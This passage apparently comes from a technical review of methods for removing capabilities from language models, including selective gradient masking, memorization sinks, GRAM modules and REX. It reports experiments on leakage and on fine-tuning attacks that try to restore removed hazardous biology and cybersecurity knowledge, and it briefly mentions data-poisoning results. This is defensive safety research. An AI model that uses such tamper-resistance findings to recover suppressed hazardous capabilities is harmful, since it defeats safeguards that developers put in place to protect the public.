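In every experiment where the researchers deleted part of a language model, they also damaged what they wanted to keep. Fine-tuning repaired some of the damage. This usually took two steps or fewer in the story model, but 32 much larger steps in the virology model, whose loss on general text had risen by nearly 2.

The results also depended heavily on the settings. A developer has to choose which tokens to route, which layers and how many neurons to send them to, how strongly to mask the rest of the network, and how large a penalty to add. Cloud and colleagues found it hard to balance removal against retained performance. When they routed to attention heads instead of neurons, deletion hurt performance on the retain data much more. They also chose each token's mask without considering the surrounding text, which might not work for a capability that can't be identified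 from particular words. Tuning these settings by trial and error is practical for a model with 28 million weights but might not be for a frontier model.

Some critics doubt that developers would accept the performance penalty even with good settings. They argue that earlier attempts to divide networks into modules never became standard because a network that shares all its weights among all its data learns more from the same training. One researcher who reviewed the work online was unsure whether the penalty of such methods could ever fall below a factor of ten, but expected absorption to be crucial in large training runs. The method's developers said that too large a penalty was the most likely reason it would fail.

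Separation does not always reduce performance. Gururangan and colleagues compared DEMix models with ordinary ones that used the same computation per update. With 125 million weights on each processor, average perplexity was 18.4 for DEMix and 20.6 for the ordinary models (lower is better). With 1.3 billion, it was 13.8 for both. The DEMix models needed more memory because they had more weights in total, 7 billion in the larger case.

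The effect of separation varied by domain, which the averages don't show. In the larger models, it helped with computer science papers and product reviews but raised perplexity on Reddit comments from 28.4 to 30.6. Gururangan and colleagues attribute this to Reddit's overlap with other sources, which lets an ordinary model apply what it learns from one source to another. Mixing several experts at once lowered the figure to 28.1. This matters for safety because, if overlap makes separation hurt performance, removing virology from a model that should still understand medicine may do more damage than removing a self-contained subject.

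Routing needs only a small region for the forget data and can use the whole network for every prediction, so it should give up less sharing than DEMix. How much it slows learning also depends on the kind of mask. The later version by Shilov and colleagues, which masks weights instead of activations, slowed general learning by about 5% or 6% in a model with 254 million weights. That is far less than a factor of ten, though the model was also far smaller than those developers deploy.

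Routing only during a short final stage of training would avoid most of the expense. The ERA paper reports unsuccessful attempts to do this by fine-tuning models that had already learned the forget data.

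## Selective gradient masking when labels are wrong

Absorption is most useful when a developer cannot label every example correctly. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM), a version of gradient routing for this situation. Cloud and colleagues had found the first evidence for absorption in models trained on children's stories, but their masks acted on activations, and deleting part of the network damaged the rest. SGTM instead masks the gradients of the weights. It also trains the rest of the network to work without the part that the developer will delete.

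### Three groups of examples

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing attention heads and a feedforward layer. Before training, the developer sets aside a few heads and a few of the feedforward layer's hidden units in every block. Shilov and colleagues call the weights of these parts forget weights and all the others retain weights. In both of their main experiments, they set aside one of the 32 heads in each block, along with 64 hidden units out of 2,048 in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger.

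The developer then labels the training examples that a classifier confidently identifies as forget or retain data, and leaves the uncertain ones unlabelled.

| Examples | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network | Gradients for retain weights set to zero | Forget weights |
| Labelled retain | Forget weights set to zero | Ordinary | Retain weights |
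| Unlabelled | Whole network | Ordinary | All weights |

On labelled forget examples, the program computes every gradient as usual, then discards those for the retain weights. On labelled retain examples, it sets the forget weights' activations to zero, so the network predicts without those weights and they receive no gradient. After training, the developer permanently sets the forget weights to zero.

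Setting a weight's gradient to zero doesn't always stop the weight from changing, because Adam and similar optimizers update each weight using a running average of its recent gradients. SGTM gives each set of weights its own optimizer, which can skip its update when that set is masked. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) adopted the same arrangement for models with several removable modules.

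### Why the mask acts on weights

A small network shows what changes when the mask moves from activations to weights. An early forget weight u multiplies an input of 1 to give s = u·1. The next layer has a forget unit f = a1·s and a retain unit r = b1·s, and the output is y = a2·f + b2·r. If b1 is 2 and all the other weights are 1, the output is 3. With a target of 2 and a loss of ½(y − 2)², the gradient of the loss with respect to y is 1.

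| Weight | Group | True gradient | Mask on activation r | Mask on retain weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | Forget | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| a1 | Forget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b1 | Retain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | Forget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b2 | Retain | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Masking r stops the update to b1, but b2 comes after the block and still learns from the forget example. This leakage puts forget knowledge in weights the developer intends to keep. The mask also cuts the signal for u from 3 to 1, because it removes the part that would have travelled back through r. So u, which is supposed to learn from this example, follows the wrong gradient. Masking the gradients of the retain weights instead stops the updates to both b1 and b2 and leaves the signal for u intact.

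In a transformer, the counterparts of b2 are the matrices through which attention heads and hidden units write their results to the residual stream. The masks that Cloud and colleagues used let forget data update these matrices. They also covered only some layers, while SGTM's masks cover all of them.

Shilov and colleagues compared the two kinds of mask while removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. By the end of training, the model with activation masks had only reached the losses that a model trained on filtered data had 20% of the way through. A version of SGTM that left the output matrices unmasked kept more general knowledge, but it had a worse trade-off between keeping that knowledge and removing biology than full SGTM or filtering did.

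### Removing Spanish when some labels are missing

In their first main experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights. They used a language model to translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained on both versions, about 1.2 billion tokens in all. They labelled a quarter of the English stories as retain data and left the rest unlabelled. To imitate a classifier that misses some forget data, they moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

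After deletion, a model might retain what it had learned about Spanish but give Spanish words such low probabilities that its loss looked very high. To correct for this, the researchers trained one extra number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary to raise or lower that token's score in every context. They applied the same correction to the filtered models.

When every Spanish story was labeled, filtering removed Spanish about as well as SGTM. Once even a few lacked labels, the filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly, while SGTM's fell more slowly. At every share of missing labels tested, SGTM had a higher loss on Spanish than either filtering or the older activation masks.

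SGTM was worse than filtering at English. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, its final loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. A model that is weaker overall would have a higher loss on Spanish too, so Shilov and colleagues also compared the models at points in training where their losses on English were equal. SGTM still had the higher loss on Spanish, and by the end of training this loss was nearly as high as that of a model that had never seen Spanish.

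Further runs varied how often the classifier missed Spanish and how often it flagged English by mistake. SGTM's advantage in forgetting was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish, and it disappeared when the classifier caught everything. Developers can often get closer to catching everything by flagging more documents, but they then lose more harmless text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used data filtering to try to remove medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering was highly sensitive to label noise, but even a poor classifier could filter well if they set it to flag more text and had enough computation for training. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents removed as much medical knowledge with less loss of biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM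 only with filters that drop whole documents, so we don't know whether it also outperforms token filtering.

### How much leaks into the rest of the network

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve linking the amount of Spanish in training to the loss on new Spanish stories. For any SGTM model, they could read off how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They defined leakage as that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the SGTM model's training data.

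In one run, 20% of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was about 0.007. A filtered model trains normally on whatever the filter misses, so its leakage is 1 by definition.

Leakage in the model with 64 million weights stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The researchers also tested three smaller models, the smallest with 8 million weights, and found that larger models leaked less at every share of missing labels. They contrast this with research on data poisoning, where the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If that also holds for examples a filter misses, larger models will need more accurate filters,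 while SGTM may become more tolerant of errors.

This trend covers only an eightfold range of model sizes, all far below those of deployed models. The forget region also had the same number of heads and hidden units in every model, so it made up a smaller share of larger models. The researchers calculated leakage without the correction for very low token probabilities. Anything that raised the loss on Spanish without removing knowledge of it, including general damage to the model, would make leakage look smaller than it was.

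### Which weights unlabelled examples change

Absorption should produce low leakage, but low leakage does not show which weights the unlabelled examples changed. To find out, Shilov and colleagues gave new English and Spanish stories to an SGTM model trained with perfect labels, using no masks, as if the stories were unlabelled. They recorded the gradient each story produced in the forget weights and the retain weights separately. Because the two sets of weights differ greatly in size, they divided the magnitude of each gradient by the magnitude of the weights it would change.

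By this relative measure, Spanish stories mostly changed the forget weights, and English stories mostly changed the retain weights. The forget weights also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. This is more direct evidence for absorption than the losses Cloud and colleagues measured.

The difference was much smaller for the retain weights, which received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish would still have changed them considerably. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these gradients also matters, but they did not measure it. The model had also finished training with every label available. Early in training, before the forget weights have learned any Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story is unlikely to change them more than the rest of the network.

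In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) found possible signs of absorption in more realistic data. They trained six models on Wikipedia with biology as the forget data, using SGTM for between none and all of the training steps. With more SGTM, the models' internal representations of biology articles moved further from those of other topics. Representations of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from those of the remaining topics, by a quarter to a third as much, although SGTM had treated these articles the same as the remaining topics. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that unlabelled biology in these articles caused the shift.

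The researchers never deleted the forget weights, but the separation still helped when they applied standard unlearning methods to the finished models. For the same amount of forgetting, models trained with the most SGTM lost less of what the researchers wanted to keep. The loss was about a quarter as large under two methods and about three quarters as large under another, though that last difference was within the margin of error.

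### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For their larger experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article only one label, so an article labelled as medicine could contain unlabelled biology. They used all the biology articles as labelled forget data and a random tenth of the others as labelled retain data.

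They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps.

To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach each one, and reported the difference from a full training run as a penalty. A penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of the computation.

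| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative figures mean that filtering produced better general performance than ordinary training. All of the filtered models' training steps used the remaining articles, so these models were trained on more text about general topics. SGTM had the small penalty of 5% or 6% mentioned earlier.

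An ordinary model trained with 5% of the computation would do as well on biology as the weakly filtered model, and one trained with 1% would do as well as the SGTM model. SGTM also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strict filter, so it seems to have learned from articles on those subjects without picking up as much of their biology. But it kept far less of that knowledge than the weak filter. A developer who needs a model to be good at medicine might prefer the weak filter, even though it removed slightly less biology.

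The higher loss on biology came from many tokens, not a few extreme failures. Shilov and colleagues also tried removing articles on the military and warfare. At equal loss on the remaining topics, SGTM again had a higher loss on the removed subject than either filter.

Much of SGTM's effect came from keeping the model from learning biology in the first place. The model's penalty on biology was already 85% before deletion, perhaps because only the small forget region could learn from biology articles. A looser version had four times as many hidden units in the forget region and left the embeddings and some output matrices unmasked. Its penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after, so it learned the subject better but also kept more of it after deletion.

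### Retraining as a test of removal

Anyone with access to a model's weights can try to restore a missing capability by fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues simulated this attack by training all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until the loss on biology matched the ordinary model's. For comparison, they also attacked an ordinary model after trying to remove its knowledge of biology with RMU, the unlearning method Cloud and colleagues had used.

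RMU disrupts a finished model's activations on forget text and protects those on retain text. If h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ its original value and u a random direction, the loss to be minimized has the form

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where c sets how far to push the forget activations and α how strongly to protect the retain activations. Shilov and colleagues set c to 20 and α to 100. They applied the loss at layer 7 of the model's 16 and updated only the feedforward weights in layers 5 to 7. Every other weight kept its original value, so fine-tuning might only have to undo the disruption in those three layers.

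| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM's slightly weaker general performance might have made it slower to retrain. To test this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their loss on general topics was about the same as SGTM's. SGTM recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which they take to mean that it had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

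Rathi and Radford also found that RMU was easier to reverse than filtering. In their largest models, regaining medical performance took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after a method that replaced medical tokens with a placeholder.

Slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is absent, however. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) used the filtered and unfiltered 6.9-billion-weight models from *Deep Ignorance*. Altering the weights that attention heads use to compare tokens, in a single pass that took little compute, left the unfiltered model's outputs unchanged but made it slower to retrain than the filtered one. The two-weight network y = w2·(w1·x) shows how this can happen. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 20 and 0.3, but the gradients differ, and so does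 the speed of learning.

Deliberate suppression can also slow relearning far more than filtering does. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them for occasional steps with a reversed gradient, which raised the loss on medical text. In a model with about 1 billion weights, regaining the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers took 2.09 million tokens with this method, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. These counts are far lower than those for Wikipedia, but the two experiments used different text and models, so the counts can only be meaningfully compared within each experiment.

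The filtered model was trained on the fewest medical documents. A twentyfold difference from that model therefore probably reflects, at least partly, how hard the weights were to retrain, not just how little medical knowledge they contained. Whatever its cause, resistance to retraining is valuable to a developer who releases a model's weights, but it is weaker evidence about what the model knows.

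Shilov and colleagues relied on loss throughout because their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge to give useful results. Loss may not reflect how much a model can help someone trying to cause harm. Chen, Tucker and colleagues tested filtering more directly in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut accuracy on an evaluation of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline.

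SGTM's experiments also used Spanish and ordinary biology in place of hazardous knowledge. The forget data probably made up a larger share of training than hazardous text would in practice. The models did not use the mixture-of-experts design of many modern systems, in which different inputs use different parts of the network. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could still get the model to use dangerous information by putting it in the prompt.

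The missing labels in the Spanish experiment were a random sample, which favours absorption. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) contrasts such random errors with those of monitors that consistently miss a particular kind of behaviour.

### Neurons that collect memorized text

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) applied a related idea to a narrower problem. Language models often memorize passages repeated many times in their training data, including private or copyrighted text. Removing the repeats would prevent this, but training on them can improve a model's general ability. Ghosal and colleagues wanted to keep that benefit and delete only the memorized wording.

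The researchers first tried to find and delete the neurons responsible for memorization after ordinary training. They had trained their model on 20,000 children's stories once each and on another 100 stories 128 times each. When the repeated text contained strings of random tokens, one existing method removed them effectively. When it consisted of ordinary stories, the same method removed less of the memorized text and damaged the rest of the model more. The researchers concluded that a model can memorize natural text using the same neurons that support its general language ability.

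Ghosal and colleagues next tried strict gradient masks modelled on those of Cloud and colleagues. In each feedforward layer, repeated stories could update only a set of memorization neurons, and all other stories could update only the remaining neurons. Even before the memorization neurons were deleted, the model had a significantly higher loss on new stories than an ordinary model. Ghosal and colleagues concluded that a network needs some neurons that learn from all the data, and that these masks had kept shared knowledge from forming.

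Deleting the memorization neurons then made the model worse, and the damage grew as training continued. This happens because the memorization neurons still take part in every forward pass. Suppose the output on ordinary text is *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from a memorization neuron, *b* comes from a general one, and the correct output is 1. If training on the repeated stories has set *a* to 0.3, training on ordinary text will bring *b* to 0.7. Deleting *a* then leaves an output of 0.7, although *b* would have reached 1 if *a* had been absent during training.

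Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and prove that it occurs in a simple linear network. SGTM counters it by setting the forget weights to zero on labelled retain examples. Unlabelled examples update the whole network, so shared knowledge can still form.

Ghosal and colleagues finally proposed switching neurons on and off instead of masking gradients. In their story experiment, 70% of the neurons in each feedforward layer were active on all text. The other 30% formed a pool of "memorization sinks". Each document's identification number determined which sinks, about 30% of the pool, were active whenever it appeared. Backpropagation then computed exact gradients for the active neurons and none for the inactive ones. After training, the researchers removed the whole pool.

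Memorized text accumulates in the sinks because they lose less of it than the shared neurons do. Many documents reinforce general knowledge, but only repeats of a document reinforce its exact wording. Training on other documents between repeats partly erases that wording from the shared neurons. A sink is active on fewer documents, so it preserves more of the wording. Once the sinks hold the wording, the shared neurons are under less pressure to memorize it, as in absorption.

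In the story experiment, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. When a model was trained with memorization sinks and the sinks were then deleted, its loss on those stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. Its loss on new stories was similar to the ordinary model's and lower than that of a model trained without the repeated stories.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained a model with 360 million weights on 1 billion tokens and another with 1.7 billion weights on 2 billion tokens. The data were mostly web text, with a small number of repeated children's stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. Some memorization therefore remained, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could extract the memorized text.

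The method depends on recognizing repeated documents, but nobody has to decide which text is harmful. In the larger experiments, the program calculated each identification number from the document's exact tokens, so a lightly edited copy would usually get a different number and different sinks. In the smaller story experiment, the method still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong number, but it was much less effective at 50%. It also failed when each document activated 70% of the pool, probably because other documents then overwrote the sinks too often.

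Ghosal and colleagues suggest that assigning identification numbers by topic could isolate whole subjects in the same way. That would be harder than isolating exact wording. Other documents overwrite exact wording in the shared neurons, but documents about virology would keep reinforcing one another's content there.

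## Removable modules for switching capabilities off

SGTM yields two versions of a model, one with the forget weights and one without them, but a developer might want more. A vetted biosecurity laboratory might need advanced virology but no knowledge of cyberattacks, a security company might need the reverse, and the public might get neither. Training a separate model on filtered data for each group would work, but each model would require a full training run. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a way to get all the versions from one run.

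### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM adds extra neurons to every feedforward (MLP) layer of a transformer, grouped into one small module for each restricted domain. The layer's ordinary neurons form the core. The layer's output is the sum of the core's output and the outputs of whichever modules are on, so a developer removes a capability by leaving its module out of the sum. Because the core takes part in every forward pass, a module only has to add what is specific to its domain, whereas each expert in DEMix had to learn basic language for itself.

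Two probabilities control the training:

- **On restricted text**, such as a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text. The general weights, which include the core, the attention heads and the embeddings, learn from it only with a set probability and otherwise stay frozen.
- **On general text**, the core usually works alone. With a second set probability, one randomly chosen module joins it and learns too.

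The random module prepares the model for ordinary use. A biosecurity laboratory, for example, will also ask its model about spreadsheets while the virology module is on. If that module had never processed general text in training, its output on such text could disturb the core's predictions. But if a module were always on during training, the core would come to depend on it, as in the co-adaptation Ghosal and colleagues described.

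### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio. They take a model's loss on a domain and find when an ordinary model, trained on all the data, reached the same loss. The ratio is the share of the ordinary model's training completed by then. For example, if the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and reached the evaluated model's virology loss after 60,000, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio equals 1 minus the penalty that Shilov and colleagues reported for SGTM.

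Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in the ratio. For example, if loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, a loss 5% above the ordinary model's gives a ratio of about 0.61. Even a model that never trained on a domain has a ratio well above 0, because general text teaches it grammar and common words. The realistic target for removal is therefore the ratio of a filtered model.

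In tests on children's stories, letting the general weights learn from all the restricted text instead of none raised the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general text and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on. It also raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module had been removed, so removing a module took away much less of the capability.

When training on general text used no modules, the ratio on that text was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. Using a random module on 40% to 80% of general batches brought both figures to about 0.93. Using one on every general batch lowered the ratio with all modules off to 0.79.

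### From story topics to virology

In the first main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights on 2 million synthetic stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had a module, and the other 44 were general data. They compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained on the general stories alone and four trained on the general stories plus one of the four topics.

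They also tested LoRA adapters and an unlearning method called MaxEnt. For the adapters, they trained a model on general stories, froze it, and trained one adapter for each topic. MaxEnt trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when given text it is meant to forget. Finally, they briefly retrained every model on the topics it was supposed to lack.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
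|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering in every column. LoRA's lower figures for removed topics partly reflect a weaker model, since it also did worse on general stories. In one sample, a boy wakes to a whirring sound outside. In GRAM's story, he finds a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module is on, but sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off. The filtered model also produced a robot.

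GRAM still separated the topics when the number of modules rose from 4 to 20. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on kept topics. Removal became slightly less effective, perhaps because the researchers divided a fixed amount of restricted text among more topics.

The next experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. The restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialist code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that unfamiliar headings and citations would not distort the comparison.

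Averaged over five configurations, GRAM was again about as good as filtering at keeping and removing domains, and its performance on general text stayed near that of the ordinary model. Filtering needed five times as much training computation. A developer can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Increasing this number for the virology module raised the virology ratio smoothly to about 0.98, while the ratio on general text stayed flat.

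To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed domain, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, whereas fine-tuning restored most of what MaxEnt had removed. The attack was modest, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computation could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

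### Whether the masks are needed

In the experiment with 800 million weights, LoRA adapters on a filtered model did about as well as GRAM on every measure, including resistance to fine-tuning, with the same amount of training computation. An earlier ICML abstract by Roland and colleagues, which used another name for GRAM, reported that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA.

This is a serious challenge to GRAM, because the LoRA method needs no masks that vary with the data. If the labels are right, the frozen model has never learned from restricted text, and deleting an adapter restores that model exactly. GRAM offers no such guarantee, and in this experiment its general weights learned from half of the restricted batches.

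In models with 100 million weights, GRAM and the method that trains a filtered model first each worked about equally well whether the removable modules were extra neurons or LoRA adapters. Results depended instead on how and when the restricted text entered training. The small amount of restricted text and the single pass through the data may have favoured adapters, which might lack the capacity for a much larger domain.

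GRAM did better in two other tests. The first turned on several modules together. Four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. With all four on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on. Adding four LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every category. Roland and colleagues cannot yet explain the difference, and their comparison did not cover the ten combinations of two or three modules.

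The second test removed half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-weight model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general data. GRAM turned on every module for this text and allowed updates to all the weights. After removal, the ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99.

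Absorption would explain this result, but the test does not fully confirm it, because Roland and colleagues measured only the configuration with every module removed. Unlabelled virology text could have trained the cybersecurity module as well as the virology module without affecting the score. In that case, a developer who kept the cybersecurity module would also keep some virology knowledge. Roland and colleagues also had to shrink the core slightly and make the modules much smaller to get good performance. As with SGTM, the missing labels were a random sample, and they list non-random errors as an open question.

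### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million weights and about 1 billion tokens to 5 billion weights and about 100 billion tokens. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the ratio on removed domains fell and the fine-tuning attack recovered less. Part of the drop in recovery comes from the test design, because every attacker got the same half-million tokens, which were a smaller share of the larger models' training data. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

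Larger models had lower ratios, but in absolute terms they were still better than smaller ones at the domains they were supposed to lack. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and the ordinary one gains more from specialist text as it grows. Absolute performance matters more than the ratio to a developer worried about what a model can do.

Rathi and Radford found the same relative trend when they filtered medical tokens. Their filtered model with 1.8 billion weights did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation.

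One apparent gain at 5 billion weights came from a change in the training code. Large models usually process a batch in several pieces and add up the gradients before updating the weights. In the smaller GRAM models, all the pieces of a batch followed the same masking rule. For the largest model, the researchers set the mask separately for each piece and ran any frozen module on detached copies of its weights, so that no gradient could reach the real ones.

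In a single comparison at 200 million weights, this change raised GRAM's ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed domains at about 0.7. An ordinary model also improved, from 0.76 to 1.00, because each update now contained a better mixture of data. The jump at 5 billion weights is therefore not evidence that GRAM's modules learn better in larger models.

All of these models were plain text predictors. Nobody has shown how to train a GRAM model to follow requests (instruction tuning) without disturbing the separation. Roland and colleagues also note that they measured only loss, and that entangled capabilities could defeat any method of this kind, including filtering. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that GRAM has not been used in any of its production models and that it is "not sure it ever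 will be."

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be in place from the start of training, but many developers already have a trained model that contains hazardous knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move that knowledge to a removable part of the model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each feedforward layer contains many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, such as 8 out of 256.

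The method first finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most often relative to general text. It adds copies of them to the model and scales down the originals to between 30% and 70% of their strength. Training then continues with three constraints:

- Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text only the original ones. Both can update the router.
- General text cannot use the new experts in the forward pass, so the original ones must manage alone.
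- Two extra losses train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them.

The attention layers and other shared weights stay frozen. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts activations on the text to be forgotten, to remove what remains of the capability.

Jin and colleagues ran six experiments, testing biology and cybersecurity on three open models. In four of them, the new experts had a learning rate of zero during the move, so hazardous text trained only the router and the new experts kept what they had copied. The mask still prevented the original experts from learning more hazardous material, but it added nothing to the new ones.

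The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The last three rows show accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed.

| Model version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
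| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Deletion and RMU, experts restored for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Deleting the removable experts took away about a third of the score above chance in two models and a sixth in the other, so most of the knowledge remained. In Intern-S2, the loss was specific to those experts, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely changed the score. The gradient mask alone made deletion less effective. With the mask but without the forward-pass rule or the router losses, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% after deletion instead of 64.3%.

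REX's best results after fine-tuning depend on restoring the new experts before fine-tuning and deleting them again afterward. Jin and colleagues argue that the router sends related tokens to those experts during fine-tuning, so deleting them again also removes what the model relearned. Someone who downloads the public version does not have the removed experts, so their situation is closer to the row above, where Qwen3.5's score climbed back to 63.0%. They could also train on hazardous text, an attack Jin and colleagues did not test. GRAM was tested against this attack, though in much smaller models and with loss as the only measure.

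The method also removes some useful knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, deletion followed by RMU lowered scores by 4.0 to 5.6 points in the biology experiments, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 points for RMU alone. Accuracy on biology and health questions fell by 20 to 22 points. In one cybersecurity experiment, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. For biology, the move took 209 million to 273 million tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what training a new model takes.

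### A switch for every source

GRAM needs a module for each domain, which would be impractical for a developer who might have to remove any one of millions of documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) extended their memorization sinks to this problem in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. In their models, called NULLs, the name of a text's source (an article, publisher or topic) determines which sinks are active.

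The main experiment with NULLs used a model with 1 billion weights, trained on Wikipedia with each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each feedforward layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. Two articles therefore had only 1.25 sinks per layer in common on average. GRAM sometimes blocks restricted text from updating the general weights, but NULLs always allow these updates and rely on the sinks to learn source-specific facts first.

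To make the model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues turned off that article's sinks and turned on those of the most similar article. The model mostly lost facts that appeared only in the forgotten article and kept facts that also appeared in others. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Two methods that unlearned by changing the weights damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the facts unique to the article. On four general benchmarks, the NULLs model averaged 56.0% and a standard transformer averaged 55.5%.

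A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source, alongside 5,000 clusters of web text. With the books' sinks switched off, the model predicted the books no better than a model that had never read them, and relearned them at about the same rate. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed the effects of a standard unlearning method within ten steps. So sinks can isolate a whole topic when all its text has the same label. Virology would be harder to isolate, because its content probably overlaps with other text far more than details about Hogwarts do.

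The developer has to choose the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues have no solution yet for removal requests that do not match those sources. Turning sinks off protects a model only while the developer controls it. Anyone with the weights, the name of a source and the rule that assigns its sinks could turn them on again. The developer could set those neurons to zero before releasing the model, but other sources use them too, and the experiments did not test this.

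### Re-deriving what is missing

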